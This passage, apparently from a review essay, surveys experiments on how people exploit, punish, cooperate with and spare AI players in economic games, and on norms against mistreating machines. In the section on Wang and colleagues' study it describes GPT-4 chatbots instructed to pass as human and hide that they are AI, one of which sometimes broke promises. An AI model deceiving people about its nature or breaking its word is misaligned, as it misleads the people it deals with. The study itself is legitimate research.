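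### When a person stands to lose

In some of their later experiments, Karpus and colleagues took a first step towards giving exploitation a victim by telling participants that the AI's earnings would go to "the institution which the AI represents". These participants still exploited the AI in the trust game. But many people who would never take a dollar from a stranger might take one from an unnamed institution, and the researchers acknowledge that benefiting an institution is different from benefiting a particular person.

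In a later study, *Exploiting the machine* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025), people played prisoner's dilemmas in a laboratory, either with humans or with an artificial agent that acted "as a human and on behalf of a human". Some games lasted one round and others several.

People were as likely to cooperate with the artificial agent as with a human in the one-round games, but less likely to in the repeated games. Participants who said they expected their partner to cooperate were more likely to exploit an artificial agent than a human, even though the agent was acting for a person.

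An earlier experiment by the same team, *The "Human Factor" in Prisoner's Dilemma Cooperation* (2021), helps to interpret this. Its AI player was trained on data from sessions between humans to imitate their decisions. Unlike Karpus and colleagues' participants, those in this experiment had a financial reason to report their expectations honestly. At the start of each task, they expected about as much cooperation from the AI as from a human. Yet in the repeated games, cooperation ranged from 60% to 80% with humans and only from 20% to 40% with the AI. Participants also described their decisions against the AI as less emotional, and the researchers concluded that people lacked empathy with the machine and weren't afraid of it.

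The later experiment counts against the claim that people exploit AI players only because no person loses money. Participants exploited an agent acting "on behalf of a human" more readily than a person they faced directly. If that human received the agent's earnings, as the phrase suggests, exploiting the agent meant taking money from a person.

The one-round games, though, fit the claim quite well. Karpus and colleagues' American participants cooperated less with an AI than with a person in a single round when nobody collected the AI's money, while participants in Spain showed no such gap when the AI acted for someone. The comparison is rough, since the two studies differed in country, setting and instructions. It agrees with von Schenk and colleagues' finding that people share more with a machine when a person gets its money, but still less than with a person they play directly.

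A single round is also the cleaner test of whether people care about their partner. In a repeated game, you may cooperate with a human only because you fear retaliation, and defect against a machine because you expect it to forgive you or react more slowly. Defecting when you correctly predict that the machine will cooperate in this round would still count as exploitation, but part of the difference between humans and machines would come from strategy about later rounds, not from a lack of empathy.

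Even the remaining exploitation is hard to use as evidence about how people treat AI, because the victim in the Spanish experiment was a human. Participants may have found it easier to take that person's money because a program stood in between, which would be a worrying sign of how people treat each other through machines. The program itself never seemed to suffer, so the experiment doesn't show that participants would be indifferent if it did.

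People may treat AI players differently when they can converse with them. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 126 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a chatbot running on GPT-5.2. Some participants chatted with it before every round, and others only before the first round of each match. Cooperation with the chatbot was high and at first comparable to the level among 108 people who had played with other humans in an earlier experiment. Participants didn't know in advance which round would be the last, so even a selfish player could gain by cooperating. They could also use the chat to agree on a plan with the chatbot, which wasn't possible with the silent AI players in Karpus and colleagues' experiments. The high early cooperation may therefore have come more from being able to make a deal with the chatbot than from any concern for it.

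## Punishing an unfair machine

When an AI player keeps nearly all the money for itself, many people will give up some of their own to reduce its share. This costly punishment is odd if they believe the machine feels nothing, because it can't mind the loss. People punish machines across experiments, but results differ on whether they do so as readily as they punish each other.

### Ten cents or nothing

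The clearest numbers come from an ultimatum game in *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026). Researchers told 630 people recruited through Prolific that another player would propose how to divide $1. Some read that this player was another participant, and the rest read that it was a recently developed AI. Everyone then saw the same preset proposal, which gave the participant 10 cents and the proposer 90 cents.

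The players would earn those amounts only if the participant accepted. Otherwise both would earn nothing, so refusing cost the participant 10 cents and the proposer 90. There was no second round in which the proposer could offer more.

Of the 311 people who faced the AI, 158 (51%) rejected its offer, giving up 10 cents to deprive it of 90. Of the 315 who faced a human, 197 (63%) did the same. People were more lenient with the AI, and a gap of this size is unlikely to be due to chance.

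The researchers think people respond less emotionally to an AI because they see it as driven by reason. In a separate study, they asked 100 people to rate how a typical person or an AI makes decisions, from 1 (feeling) to 9 (reason). The AI averaged 8.4 and the person 4.3. Players in the ultimatum game also saw the AI as more driven by reason than the human, and in the researchers' statistical model this belief accounted for the whole difference in acceptance.

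That model is weaker evidence than it sounds, because participants described the proposer only after they had accepted or refused. Someone who has just taken 10 cents from a greedy opponent may call the opponent rational to feel better about accepting. The researchers acknowledge this and also say they can't rule out other explanations, such as that people see AI as less of a moral agent or don't expect it to follow norms of fairness.

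They also describe accepting as the reasoned choice and refusing as the emotional one, which is debatable. A person can calmly decide that upholding a rule is worth losing 10 cents. The belief that the AI is rational might also affect people's choices by changing what the offer means to them. People who would take a 90 to 10 split from a person as contempt may see the same split from a machine as the result of a calculation.

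The researchers asked how the AI made its decision but not whether it could feel, so the study can't show whether the people who refused its offer thought it would mind.

### Equal anger, less satisfaction

By contrast, a series of experiments with more than 6,000 participants found that people retaliated against unfair algorithms as often as against unfair humans, and were just as angry. Dolan (2026) describes the experiments in *We'll pay to get revenge on an algorithm*, an article for the psychology news site PsyPost.

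Dolan is almost certainly describing the work summarised in the abstract of Eng and Yam's (2026) *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm*, so the two accounts should count as one piece of evidence. The abstract lists a pilot study, four main studies and a supplemental one. In the pilot, people saw machines as capable of wrongdoing and punished them accordingly. In Study 1, people who punished a machine were less satisfied that justice had been done than people who punished a human. Studies 2 and 3 replicated only some of these findings, which is presumably why Dolan calls the evidence on closure mixed.

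The abstract doesn't include how much punishment cost or how often people chose it. The price matters when comparing machines with humans. If punishing costs a cent, mild irritation may be enough to make people punish either one. If it costs a dollar, they might pay to punish a person but not a machine.

Study 4 tested two possible reasons why punishing a machine is less satisfying. One is retribution, the wish to make a wrongdoer suffer, and the other is communication, the wish to make it understand that it did wrong. A machine that can neither suffer nor understand would frustrate both wishes. According to Dolan, people could feel more strongly that justice was done if the punished machine sounded hurt or promised to make fairer offers. Sounding hurt seems to satisfy the wish for retribution, while a promise suggests that the machine understood that it did wrong.

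Research on punishment suggests that the message may matter more to punishers than the suffering. Molnar reports experiments in which people wanted transgressors to know why they were being punished, and those who would otherwise have punished harshly were willing to be more lenient if they could explain their reasons. There was very little evidence that people wanted merely to inflict suffering, and a wish to improve the transgressor's future behaviour did not explain the results either. If people feel the same way about machines, a machine that showed it understood why it was being punished might satisfy them without showing pain.

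Most experiments can't separate these motives. *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* (Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr, 2014) points out that a punishment usually does damage and signals that someone broke a norm at the same time. An experimenter could separate the two for machines by letting participants pay to cut an AI player's earnings without the AI receiving any information about it. Participants who mainly want to send a message should then keep their money.

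Lawyers and ethicists are interested in this kind of satisfaction because it bears on what to do when an AI injures someone. Mulligan argues in *Revenge Against Robots* that punishing a robot may give its victims some psychological relief. Ungless (2025) warns of a "satisfaction gap", in which neither punishing the AI nor punishing a human in its place would satisfy victims and the public. Study 1 is evidence for part of that gap, since its participants got less satisfaction from punishing a machine.

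In a supplemental study, Eng and Yam explored whether people who can't get satisfaction from a machine would take out their frustration on human bystanders instead.

### After an unfair AI, less punishment of unfair people

Zhang, Kyung and colleagues (2025), in *AI-induced indifference*, also studied how people treat other humans after being treated unfairly by an AI, but the person participants could punish had done something wrong. In the first of two games, either an AI or a human gave participants an unfair share of money or tasks, which they had to accept. In the second, participants decided what they and other players would receive. One of the other players was a human who had acted unfairly, and participants could either give up some of their own earnings to punish this person or keep the money and leave the person unpunished.

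These experiments measure whether people are as willing to punish someone else after encountering an unfair AI as after encountering an unfair human. They don't measure revenge on the AI, because nobody could punish it.

| Experiment | Participants | Punished after an unfair AI | Punished after an unfair human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 499 | 11.7% | 18.7% |
| 2a (a year before ChatGPT's release) | 401 | 77.8% | 87.7% |
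| 2b (a year after it) | 521 | 74.2% | 84.4% |
| 3 | 1,004 | 64.0% | 77.4% |

In all four experiments, participants punished later injustice less often after an unfair share from an AI than after one from a human. The gap was about ten percentage points both before and after ChatGPT came out, so growing familiarity with chatbots doesn't seem to have changed it. Zhang and colleagues explain the gap by saying that people blamed the AI less than the human for the unfair share, and so had less desire to punish injustice when they met it again.

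The overall rate of punishment jumps after the first experiment, probably because the researchers added another player who had acted fairly. From then on, the option that punished the unfair player also rewarded the fair one, so many people may have chosen it to help the fair player. Only Experiment 1 measures punishment alone, and it has the smallest gap and the weakest statistical support. Experiment 3, in which the second game actually affected everyone's pay, has the largest gap.

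"Indifference" is also only one reading of the result. An unfair AI may make people care less about injustice, or an unfair human may make them angrier than usual, so that they punish the next offender more, while an unfair AI has no effect. A group treated fairly in the first game would show which of these happened, but Zhang and colleagues' poster describes no such group.

Both surveys and scenario studies find that people judge algorithms less harshly than humans. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (2022) reports that people are also less likely to hold a company legally liable when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does. Xu, Yu and Peng (2022), in *Algorithmic Discrimination Elicits Less Desire for Moral Punishment than Human Discrimination*, attribute this leniency to people's belief that algorithms lack free will. Karpus and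 colleagues offered much the same explanation for why Americans fail to repay a cooperative machine, since a machine without free will would deserve neither thanks nor blame.

### Why the results differ

People may refuse a low offer to punish a hostile intention, or because they dislike ending up with less than someone else, whoever caused it. The researchers behind the ultimatum study suggest that an AI proposer weakens the first motive but not the second. If an AI proposer removed the first motive completely and changed nothing else, the 51% who refused the AI's offer would be acting on other motives, and those motives would account for about four fifths of the refusals of the human's offer.

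That estimate assumes that people see no intentions in an AI, but some people probably do, and others may attribute the offer to a greedy programmer. An experiment could help test this assumption by using a random draw to set the split, with 90 cents still going to the AI. If people refused the random split as often as they refused the AI's own offer, the AI's supposed intentions would explain little of why they refuse.

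Niszczota and Antoniou found that people apply different norms to machines that decide how to split money, although they don't object to machines enforcing norms. A 90 to 10 split by an AI may therefore seem like a smaller offence than the same split by a person.

Participants in the ultimatum study read that each player would earn their share, but this doesn't specify what an AI would do with its 90 cents. If nobody collects the money, a person who wants to hurt a greedy opponent would give up 10 cents without hurting anyone, and may as well accept. A person who thinks a technology company keeps the money has more reason to refuse. Leniency towards the AI could simply mean that more people in that group thought there was nobody to punish.

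But half of the participants still refused the greedy offer. In von Schenk and colleagues' experiment, few people gave up money to lower a machine's payoff when they knew nobody would receive its earnings. A greedy offer may provoke people into making that sacrifice when they otherwise wouldn't. The comparison is loose, since von Schenk and colleagues told their participants plainly where the machine's earnings went.

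People can also punish to uphold a rule. That motive is weak in a single anonymous round, because the proposer gets no chance to improve, and the researchers chose a single round partly to exclude it. It is stronger when people think they are teaching. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, by Treiman, Ho and Kool, found that people playing the ultimatum game sacrifice money to make an AI fair when it learns from their choices. In *Do people think fast or slow when training AI*, participants who knew that they were training an AI likewise rejected unfair offers. The researchers attributed this to intuition, arguing that a deliberate trainer would accept the money, but a deliberate trainer who wanted a fair AI would also reject unfair offers.

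Talal Rahwan, a computer scientist, told PsyPost (*Groundbreaking psychology research sheds light on the trust dynamics of human-machine collectives*, 2023) that people in his team's study could signal their trustworthiness by punishing uncooperative bots. If punishing a bot improves your standing with other humans, it can benefit you even when it has no effect on the bot.

Rahwan's later work shows how much the form of the game matters. In *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners* (Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2025), nearly 2,000 people played 20 rounds of a public goods game in groups of four, with the common pot multiplied by 1.6 before each equal split. All participants played with three other humans. Some knew this, while others were deceived into believing that their partners were machines.

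In some groups, players could pay to punish one another after each round, which gave each group 240 opportunities. They used about 2% of these when they knew their partners were human, or 3% if they could also give rewards, and about 4% when their partners were supposedly machines. So if anything, people punished supposed machines more often.

Punishments were so rare that the researchers' statistical model couldn't produce an estimate. People who thought they were playing with machines also put less into the pot, so there were more low contributions to punish. The difference in rewards was much larger, so participants treated machines worse mostly by rewarding them less. When participants could only give rewards, they rewarded known humans at 73% of opportunities and supposed machines at 47%.

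Refusing an ultimatum offer is also quite different from paying to punish in a public goods game. A responder has to either accept an insulting offer or reject it and lose the money, while a player in a public goods game can move on to the next round without punishing anyone. The rates of 51% and 4% therefore don't mean that people in the first experiment were over ten times as vengeful.

None of this fully reconciles Eng and Yam's work with the rest. Their participants punished machines as often as they punished humans, while the ultimatum players punished the AI less. Chance is not an obvious explanation, because Eng and Yam's six studies had over 6,000 participants, or about 1,000 each on average. That would usually be enough to detect a gap of 12 points, though the studies that compared punishment rates may have been smaller.

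Zhang and colleagues' participants blamed the AI less than a human even though they received the unfair share themselves. This suggests that the difference may not depend on who suffers the unfairness, though it is easier to stay calm about an algorithm that discriminates against somebody else.

Another possibility is that punishment doesn't require blame. *People may punish, not blame, robots* reports three studies of a robot that admitted to doing wrong. Online, people seemed more likely to punish an unemotional robot than to blame it, but in the laboratory they were unwilling to do either. If people can punish without blaming, what Zhang and colleagues found about blame is compatible with what Eng and Yam found about punishment. The equal anger is harder to explain, since people are usually less angry with someone they blame less.

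### Hostility without belief in feelings

Psychologists who study how people judge other minds distinguish agency, the ability to think, plan and act on purpose, from experience, the capacity to feel. Dolan introduces the revenge experiments with this distinction, which helps explain why people readily punished machines but the results were disappointing. A machine with agency but no experience can do wrong but can't suffer for it. People in Ladak and colleagues' survey saw several AIs roughly this way.

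*The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (Lima, Cha and colleagues, 2021) provides the most direct evidence that people want to punish something they regard as mindless. Across two studies with 3,559 participants, people wanted to punish automated agents although they attributed no mental state to them and didn't expect the punishment to achieve deterrence or retribution. They were also unwilling to let such agents own assets, without which an agent could hardly pay a fine. However, participants were giving opinions about the law, so they could demand punishment without paying for it.

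The ultimatum players did give up money to punish the AI, but nobody asked them whether they thought it had feelings, so linking their choices to their beliefs takes a rough calculation. In a Prolific sample surveyed by Pauketat and colleagues, 11% said that sentient AI already exists and 25% weren't sure. If only people in those two groups punished machines, at most 36% of a similar sample would refuse an AI's offer. In the ultimatum study, which also recruited through Prolific, 51% refused. Unless the two samples held very different views, at least 15% of the participants punished the AI while thinking that no AI is sentient.

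A small remaining doubt about whether machines have feelings explains restraint more easily than it explains refusing a machine's unfair offer. In the AI Harm Game, a person might give up five cents because of a 1% chance that the chatbot was in agony. Someone who refuses the AI's offer in order to hurt it, and sees a 1% chance that it would feel the loss, would have to value hurting it at more than $10 to justify giving up 10 cents, which is a lot for an unfair split of one dollar. Refusal is therefore stronger evidence than restraint that people can respond socially to a machine without believing that it feels anything, even if some were protesting against the split and cared little about the machine.

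The punishment of unfair machines also makes restraint toward them harder to interpret. If people can treat an AI as an offender without thinking it can suffer, they can presumably treat it as a victim without thinking so either. People may then spare a chatbot out of the same social habits that lead them to retaliate against one, without any settled view that its welfare matters.

Human-like features can make this hostility worse. Yam, Goh and colleagues (2022), in *When your boss is a robot*, found that workers are more spiteful towards robot supervisors that seem more human. Xu and colleagues found that the desire to punish an algorithm was stronger when the algorithm was more human-like, and among people more inclined to see human traits in things. So a human-like body, which made people more protective of imaginary AIs, might make them harsher towards a machine that has just behaved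 badly.

Signs of pain can also have opposite effects. In the AI Harm Game, people often spared a pleading chatbot that had done nothing to them. But when a machine had treated people unfairly, Dolan reports, sounding hurt by its punishment could strengthen their feeling that it had got what it deserved.

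## When AI players follow fairness norms

People who refuse a greedy offer from an AI act as if the rules of fair sharing apply to machines. They may therefore also treat a fair AI player well because they think those rules require it, whatever they believe about the AI's mind.

Keeping to a fairness norm is only one reason to cooperate with a machine. A participant may also expect something in return, from the machine in a later round or from other people who are watching. A participant may also care about the machine and want it to do well, and only this reason amounts to moral concern for it.

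Researchers can rule out repayment as a motive fairly easily by letting participants move last in a game that nobody else will hear about. Separating following a norm from caring about the partner is harder, because both usually lead to the same move.

### Selfish, cooperative and fair chatbots

In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024), 1,152 students at five Chinese universities played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner in each round. Some students played with humans and others with chatbots running on GPT-4. Before choosing, each player sent their partner two short messages.

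Both players earned 70 points if they cooperated and 40 if they defected. A lone defector earned 80 and left the other player with 10. Defecting therefore gained a player 10 points against a cooperator and 30 against a defector. If p is the chance that the partner cooperates, cooperating costs an average of

10p + 30(1 − p) = 30 − 20p points.

A participant who was sure the partner would cooperate gave up only 10 points by cooperating too, while defecting would have reduced the partner's score by 60. Even a weak preference for fair play could be enough to make someone cooperate.

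The researchers instructed each chatbot to adopt one of three personalities. They told the selfish chatbot to care only about its own payoff, and the cooperative one to try to earn as much as possible for both players and to care about its partner's feelings. They told the fair one to value fairness and both players' payoffs, but to put its own payoff first. They never told a chatbot which move to make, but they told all three kinds to sound human and not to reveal that they were AI assistants.

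Half of the students knew whether they were playing with humans or "intelligent machines", and the other half knew only that their partners could be either. The table shows how much less students cooperated with each chatbot than with humans, in standard deviations (a measure of how much individuals differ from one another).

| Chatbot | How it played | Shortfall when students knew | Shortfall when they didn't know |
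|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | Usually cooperated, sometimes broke a promise | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Cooperative | Almost always cooperated | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| Selfish | Usually defected | 0.97 | 0.46 |

Only the shortfalls for the fair chatbot are small enough to be due to chance. But with 144 students in each group, a real shortfall of about a third of a standard deviation would also fit the data, so the result doesn't prove that students treated the fair chatbot exactly like a human.

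Students unsurprisingly defected against the selfish chatbot, but oddly, they also took advantage of the cooperative one, even though they rated it more trustworthy and likable than human partners. They had the least to risk by cooperating with it, because it almost never defected. Karpus and colleagues' American participants similarly exploited a silent program that they expected to cooperate.

Wang and colleagues think the fair chatbot did better because it behaved more like a person. People are often willing to cooperate but stop when others don't, and a partner who does the same may lead them to apply the usual norms of cooperation. To measure those norms, the researchers paid students for correctly guessing how often other students in the same condition had cooperated. The guesses were highest for the fair chatbot, higher even than for human partners, and they predicted students' own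 cooperation better than any other rating did.

But the students guessed after playing ten rounds, and people tend to assume that others behave as they do. The students were also asked what others did, not what they themselves thought people should do.

The guesses also cast some doubt on the claim that the fair chatbot overcame the machine penalty. Among students who guessed that others cooperated 40% to 60% of the time, those with human partners cooperated considerably more than those with fair chatbots. So students may still have felt less bound by the norm when playing with a machine, and may have cooperated as much overall only because they thought the norm was stronger.

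Self-interest may also have influenced the students' choices. The researchers argue that playing with a new partner each time removes any selfish reason to cooperate. That is true for students who thought of each machine as a separate player, but some may have thought of the "intelligent machines" as a single program with one memory, and might have worried that defecting in one round would leave them worse off in the next. The fair chatbot's occasional defections would have strengthened this worry, while students playing with the cooperative chatbot would have learned that defecting was safe. Comparing first-round choices, before students had learned anything about the machines, would help to test this.

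The researchers also found that cooperation was highest with chatbots that occasionally broke their promises. This finding combines all three personalities, which differed greatly in how often they broke promises, so it may largely reflect the differences between personalities shown in the table. To test whether a few broken promises increase cooperation, researchers would have to vary how often a chatbot breaks them while keeping its personality the same.

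Students who knew they were playing with a fair chatbot rated their partner's ability to feel lower than students playing with humans did. When students didn't know what their partners were, the two groups' ratings were about the same. Whether or not they knew, students cooperated with the fair chatbot about as much as with humans.

Among students who knew they were playing with machines, ratings of the machine's intelligence and fairness significantly predicted cooperation, but ratings of its ability to feel did not. (They did among students who didn't know, perhaps because those who credited a partner with feelings thought it was human.) This suggests that cooperation didn't depend much on believing that the machine could feel. But to show that people who think a chatbot has no feelings treat it fairly, the researchers would have to report the choices of students who gave it the lowest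 rating for ability to feel.

### One AI in a group of humans

*Normative Equivalence in human—AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) studied a public goods game with four players, three of them human. In each of ten rounds, every player received 100 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.5 and split it equally, so each token contributed returned 0.375 tokens to every player, a net loss of 0.625 for the contributor.

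The fourth player was always a very simple script, but some participants read that it was an AI and others that it was a human. One version contributed everything in every round, another contributed nothing, and a third matched the group's average contribution from the previous round. None of them was a language model or learned anything, so the results concern how people respond to the label "AI" and can't show how they respond to a modern system.

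The 236 participants contributed about 40 to 50 tokens at first and 30 to 40 by the end, whichever label they saw. The estimated difference between the labels was half a token, and a difference of more than about four tokens is unlikely. Participants gave more after rounds in which the others had given more, to the same degree under both labels. Mutzner and colleagues had predicted that the AI label would reduce contributions. They call the result "normative equivalence", meaning that the same norms sustain cooperation with and without an AI in the group, but they don't claim that people see the AI as a moral equal.

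The group's behaviour mattered more than the label, but the design made the label unlikely to have much effect. Participants saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell what the fourth player had done. They also couldn't treat it worse without treating two humans worse. A participant who kept back 10 tokens to avoid enriching the AI would have cost it 3.75 tokens and the two humans 7.5 between them, so someone who cared about the humans but not the AI still had a good reason to contribute.

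The script's strategy made no clear difference either. If a player can contribute nothing for ten rounds without noticeably changing what the others do, the others may hardly be aware of that player. The results would be the same whether people ignored the fourth player or accepted it as an equal.

After the group game, participants rated how socially appropriate it was to contribute various amounts. They strongly disapproved of contributing nothing and approved of contributing 75 or 100 tokens, again with no clear difference between the labels. But the question didn't specify whether the contributor was a human or an AI, so we can tell from the answers that people knew the norm for the game, but not whether they thought they owed anything to the AI.

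Makovi and colleagues found something similar in a public goods game. In the version without rewards or punishments, participants contributed as much when they believed one or two of their three partners were machines as when they believed all three were human. They contributed less only when they believed all three were machines. Perhaps one human in the group is enough for people to follow the usual norm, or perhaps people keep contributing as long as a human benefits.

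### Rewards and punishments together

In the basic version, participants contributed roughly 2.4 to 4 fewer tokens when they believed they were playing only with machines. Letting players only reward or only punish one another raised contributions to supposed machines but did not close the gap. When players could do both, the gap disappeared, or at least became too small to detect.

The gap between contributions with human and machine partners may have narrowed partly because people became less generous to humans. Contributions were 1.8 tokens higher with both tools than with only one when partners were supposedly machines, and one token lower when partners were known to be human. That decrease could be due to chance, but it accounts for over a third of the narrowing.

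Makovi and colleagues looked for an explanation in how participants responded to rewards. When only rewards were available, people who had just received two or three from supposed machines tended to contribute less in the next round, as if testing how little they could give and still be rewarded. Participants did not do this when punishment was also possible. The researchers stress that they arrived at this explanation after seeing the data.

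If this explanation is right, people treated the supposed machines better because behaving badly might cost them money. Fear of punishment also makes people follow norms in human groups, but it doesn't require concern for the partner.

### Sharing with a bot while people watch

Repayment can also come from onlookers. Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues (2023), in *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms*, ran five studies with 7,917 people, built around a game with four roles. A Helper decides whether to split some money equally with a Beneficiary, who has none. A Punisher sees the choice and can pay to halve the money of a Helper who kept everything. A Trustor then learns what the Helper did and decides how much money to send the Helper, and the amount triples on the way. (In some versions the Trustor deals with the Punisher instead.)

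When the Beneficiary was a bot, 59% of Helpers shared, compared with 86% when it was a human. The rate for bots is high given that few people think a bot wants money, but Helpers may have gained financially from sharing. Trustors sent 63% of their money to Helpers who had shared with a bot and 27% to Helpers who hadn't. Punishers punished 27% of the Helpers who had shared nothing with a bot.

Suppose that the Helper starts with H and the Trustor with T. A Helper who shares keeps 0.5H and receives 3 × 0.63T. A Helper who doesn't share keeps 0.865H on average, after allowing for punishment, and receives 3 × 0.27T. A purely selfish Helper, who would return nothing to the Trustor, gains by sharing if

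1.08T > 0.365H,

or in other words if the Trustor has more than about a third as much money as the Helper. Sharing with the bot can therefore be profitable for someone who cares about neither bots nor norms.

Makovi and colleagues suggest that people help bots to appear trustworthy to other humans. The Helpers' own explanations partly support this. When the Beneficiary was human, 47% mentioned principles such as morality, compared with 21% when it was a bot. The share who wanted to impress the Trustor or get more money from them fell much less, from 35% to 30%.

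Reputation doesn't replace norms entirely, however. Sharing with a bot impresses a Trustor only if the Trustor thinks it reveals something good about the Helper. The Trustors apparently did think so, since sharing with a bot raised the amount they sent by 36 percentage points. They apparently thought so more strongly when the Beneficiary was human, since sharing then raised the amount by 54 points.

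In the third study, participants said whether Helpers ought to share and guessed how many others would agree, with a bonus for accurate guesses. Participants whose guesses were 10 percentage points higher gave sharing Helpers a trust advantage about 2.6 points larger. Participants tended to underestimate how many others agreed, so the researchers tried telling Trustors that most people thought Helpers should share.

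The results were inconsistent. In the fourth study, the message increased the trust that bots earned by sharing with humans, but had no clear effect on the trust that humans earned by sharing with bots. In the fifth study, it increased the trust that humans earned but had no clear effect on the trust that bots earned. Both analyses included only people who said they believed the message, except that the fifth study's comparison group saw no message and so could not be filtered this way. People who readily believe that most others favour sharing with bots may favour it themselves, which could have created some of the difference between the groups in that study. Neither study tested whether Helpers who hear the message share more with bots.

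### Norm, repayment or concern

The table shows which reasons could explain good treatment of the AI player in these experiments and in two from earlier sections.

| Design | Repayment | Fairness norm | Concern for the AI player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma with fair chatbots | Only if students saw the machines as one player | Yes | Yes |
| One "AI" in a human group | Yes, because the group stayed together | Yes | Yes, but so could concern for the humans |
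| Rewards and punishments from supposed machines | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sharing with a bot while others watch | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second player in Karpus and colleagues' trust game | No | Yes | Yes |
| Von Schenk and colleagues' dictator game, with the machine's money going to nobody | No | Yes | Hardly, because the machine gets nothing |

Only the dictator game comes close to isolating the fairness norm. Few people in that game shared with the AI, perhaps because the norm of equal division doesn't apply when nobody gets the other half. The second players who repaid the AI in the trust game may have been following a norm or may have cared about the AI. Researchers need to measure the norm separately to find out which.

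### Paying people to report a norm

In 2013, the economists Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber devised a way to measure social norms. Participants read about an action, such as a dictator giving away £2 out of £10, and rate it on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". They earn a bonus if their rating matches the most common one among the other participants.

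Someone who sees nothing wrong with giving £2, but thinks most people would disapprove, does best by rating it inappropriate. The method therefore measures the norm rather than private opinion, and gives people little reason to try to look kind. That would be useful in research on AI, where some people may be embarrassed to admit they feel any obligation to a chatbot.

Niszczota and Antoniou used the method with 2,658 people in the UK and the US to study language models that make decisions on a person's behalf. Participants rated an equal split highest whether a person or a model made it. But they rated eight of the 11 possible splits, including the equal one, as less appropriate when a model made them. In the ultimatum game, they thought it more acceptable to refuse a generous offer from a model than the same offer from a person. There was no clear difference for low offers.

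The ratings of refusals come close to measuring a norm about how to treat a machine, but the model was acting for a person, who would lose money if its offer were refused. No published study appears to have used the method to ask how people ought to treat an AI that receives the money itself. The nearest substitute is the third study by Makovi and colleagues, which paid people for guessing how many others thought that Helpers should share, including with bots. It asked a yes-or-no question about sharing in a game where reputation was at stake, so it is weak evidence of what people think they owe a machine in private.

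Researchers could use the Krupka–Weber method to compare the main experiments on harming AI players. Separate groups would rate how socially acceptable it is to keep all the money in a dictator game with a chatbot, to defect against a chatbot that had cooperated, and to press "Harm" in the AI Harm Game. People might well find it acceptable to take a chatbot's points but unacceptable to make it beg. If so, a norm could explain why people exploit silent AI players but often spare one that pleads, without reference to their beliefs about consciousness. The researchers would still need to check whether the ratings predict what people do, especially among those who are certain that the chatbot feels nothing.

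## From game behaviour to social pressure

If people spare a pleading chatbot because they have learned that cruelty is wrong, a society could come to protect AI systems that hardly anyone in it believes to be conscious. The argument for this has four steps:

1. Even in anonymous play, people give up money to avoid harming an AI.
2. They explain this by right conduct and good character more than by the AI's feelings.
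3. So people share a norm against cruelty that covers AI systems.
4. Such a norm can protect AI systems whether or not anyone believes they are conscious.

The first step holds only for some harms. Players of the AI Harm Game spared the chatbot about half the time, but two thirds of the American second players in Karpus and colleagues' experiment exploited a silent AI player that had just cooperated with them. The word "anonymous" also needs qualifying, because participants in both experiments knew that researchers would see their choices.

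The second step relies on the reasons that participants gave afterwards, which may be more flattering than their real ones.

The third step is the weakest. Someone who returns a wallet found on an empty street, with no onlookers to pressure them, may be following a norm their parents taught them or a personal standard that few others share. A private refusal to harm a chatbot is just as ambiguous. It reflects a social norm only if people expect one another to refrain and disapprove of those who don't.

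A simple model shows what the games leave out. Let b be what someone gains by harming an AI, c the guilt or discomfort it causes them, q the chance that somebody else finds out, and d what they would pay to avoid that person's disapproval. They should hold back whenever

c + q × d > b.

Social pressure is the term q × d. In anonymous play q is close to zero, so the game shows only whether c is larger than b. Suppose a participant gains five cents by pressing "Harm" and minds doing so as much as losing two cents. In private, they press it. If there were an even chance that a friend would hear about it, and the participant would pay ten cents to avoid the friend's disapproval, social pressure would add five cents to the two. The total of seven cents would exceed the gain, so they would refrain. A participant who minds the harm as much as losing 20 cents would refrain in both cases, so their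 choices would not show whether the friend's disapproval mattered to them.

Everyone in a population could therefore be privately reluctant to harm AIs and still exert almost no social pressure, because each person assumes that the others don't care. A similar misperception appeared in one of Makovi and colleagues' studies, where participants tended to underestimate how many others thought that people ought to share, including with bots.

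The obvious test is to have some people play the AI Harm Game alone and others in front of an audience. If people spared the chatbot more often with an audience, they were probably expecting disapproval for harming it. If they spared it less often, they may have been afraid of looking silly. In Makovi and colleagues' study, all the Helpers knew that other players would learn whether they had shared with the bot, so there is no private condition for comparison.

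### How onlookers judge people who mistreat machines

Pressure also requires onlookers who disapprove, and researchers have studied such onlookers more directly. In *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) recruited 201 people through Prolific and showed each person one of three videos, about 35 seconds long. In one video, a person tore the legs off a spider-like robot one at a time. In the other two, people laughed at a robot while kicking and pushing it until it fell over. The robot was a humanoid in one of these videos and little more than a pair of walking legs in the other.

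Viewers of the two upright robots reported more anger than viewers of the spider, by a little under 0.6 standard deviations. In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) analysed the same videos and apparently the same 201 people, so the two papers count as one study. The researchers also tracked viewers' faces through webcams and found significantly more angry expressions only among people who watched the two-legged robot, which viewers had rated the eeriest of the three.

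In their written answers, people who had seen the upright robots criticised the people in the video more than they defended the robot. One asked, "If you bully a machine, would you bully a child?" Another wrote, "It seemed cruel, although it is still a machine, without feelings." The second answer matters most for the argument because its writer disapproved of the treatment while denying that the robot had feelings. Viewers of the spider were mostly unmoved. Many wondered what the person was testing, and several pointed out that owners may do what they like with their property.

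Human-likeness may be only part of the reason for this difference. The people who kicked the upright robots were laughing, whereas someone removing a spider robot's legs one by one could be an engineer testing how many it needs. Viewers may have been reacting to the mockery, and might have been just as angry if somebody had jeered at the spider robot. Yang and colleagues had no group that watched a person treat a robot normally. They also asked directly whether the treatment was morally acceptable, which is likely to draw out moral opinions that people wouldn't have volunteered.

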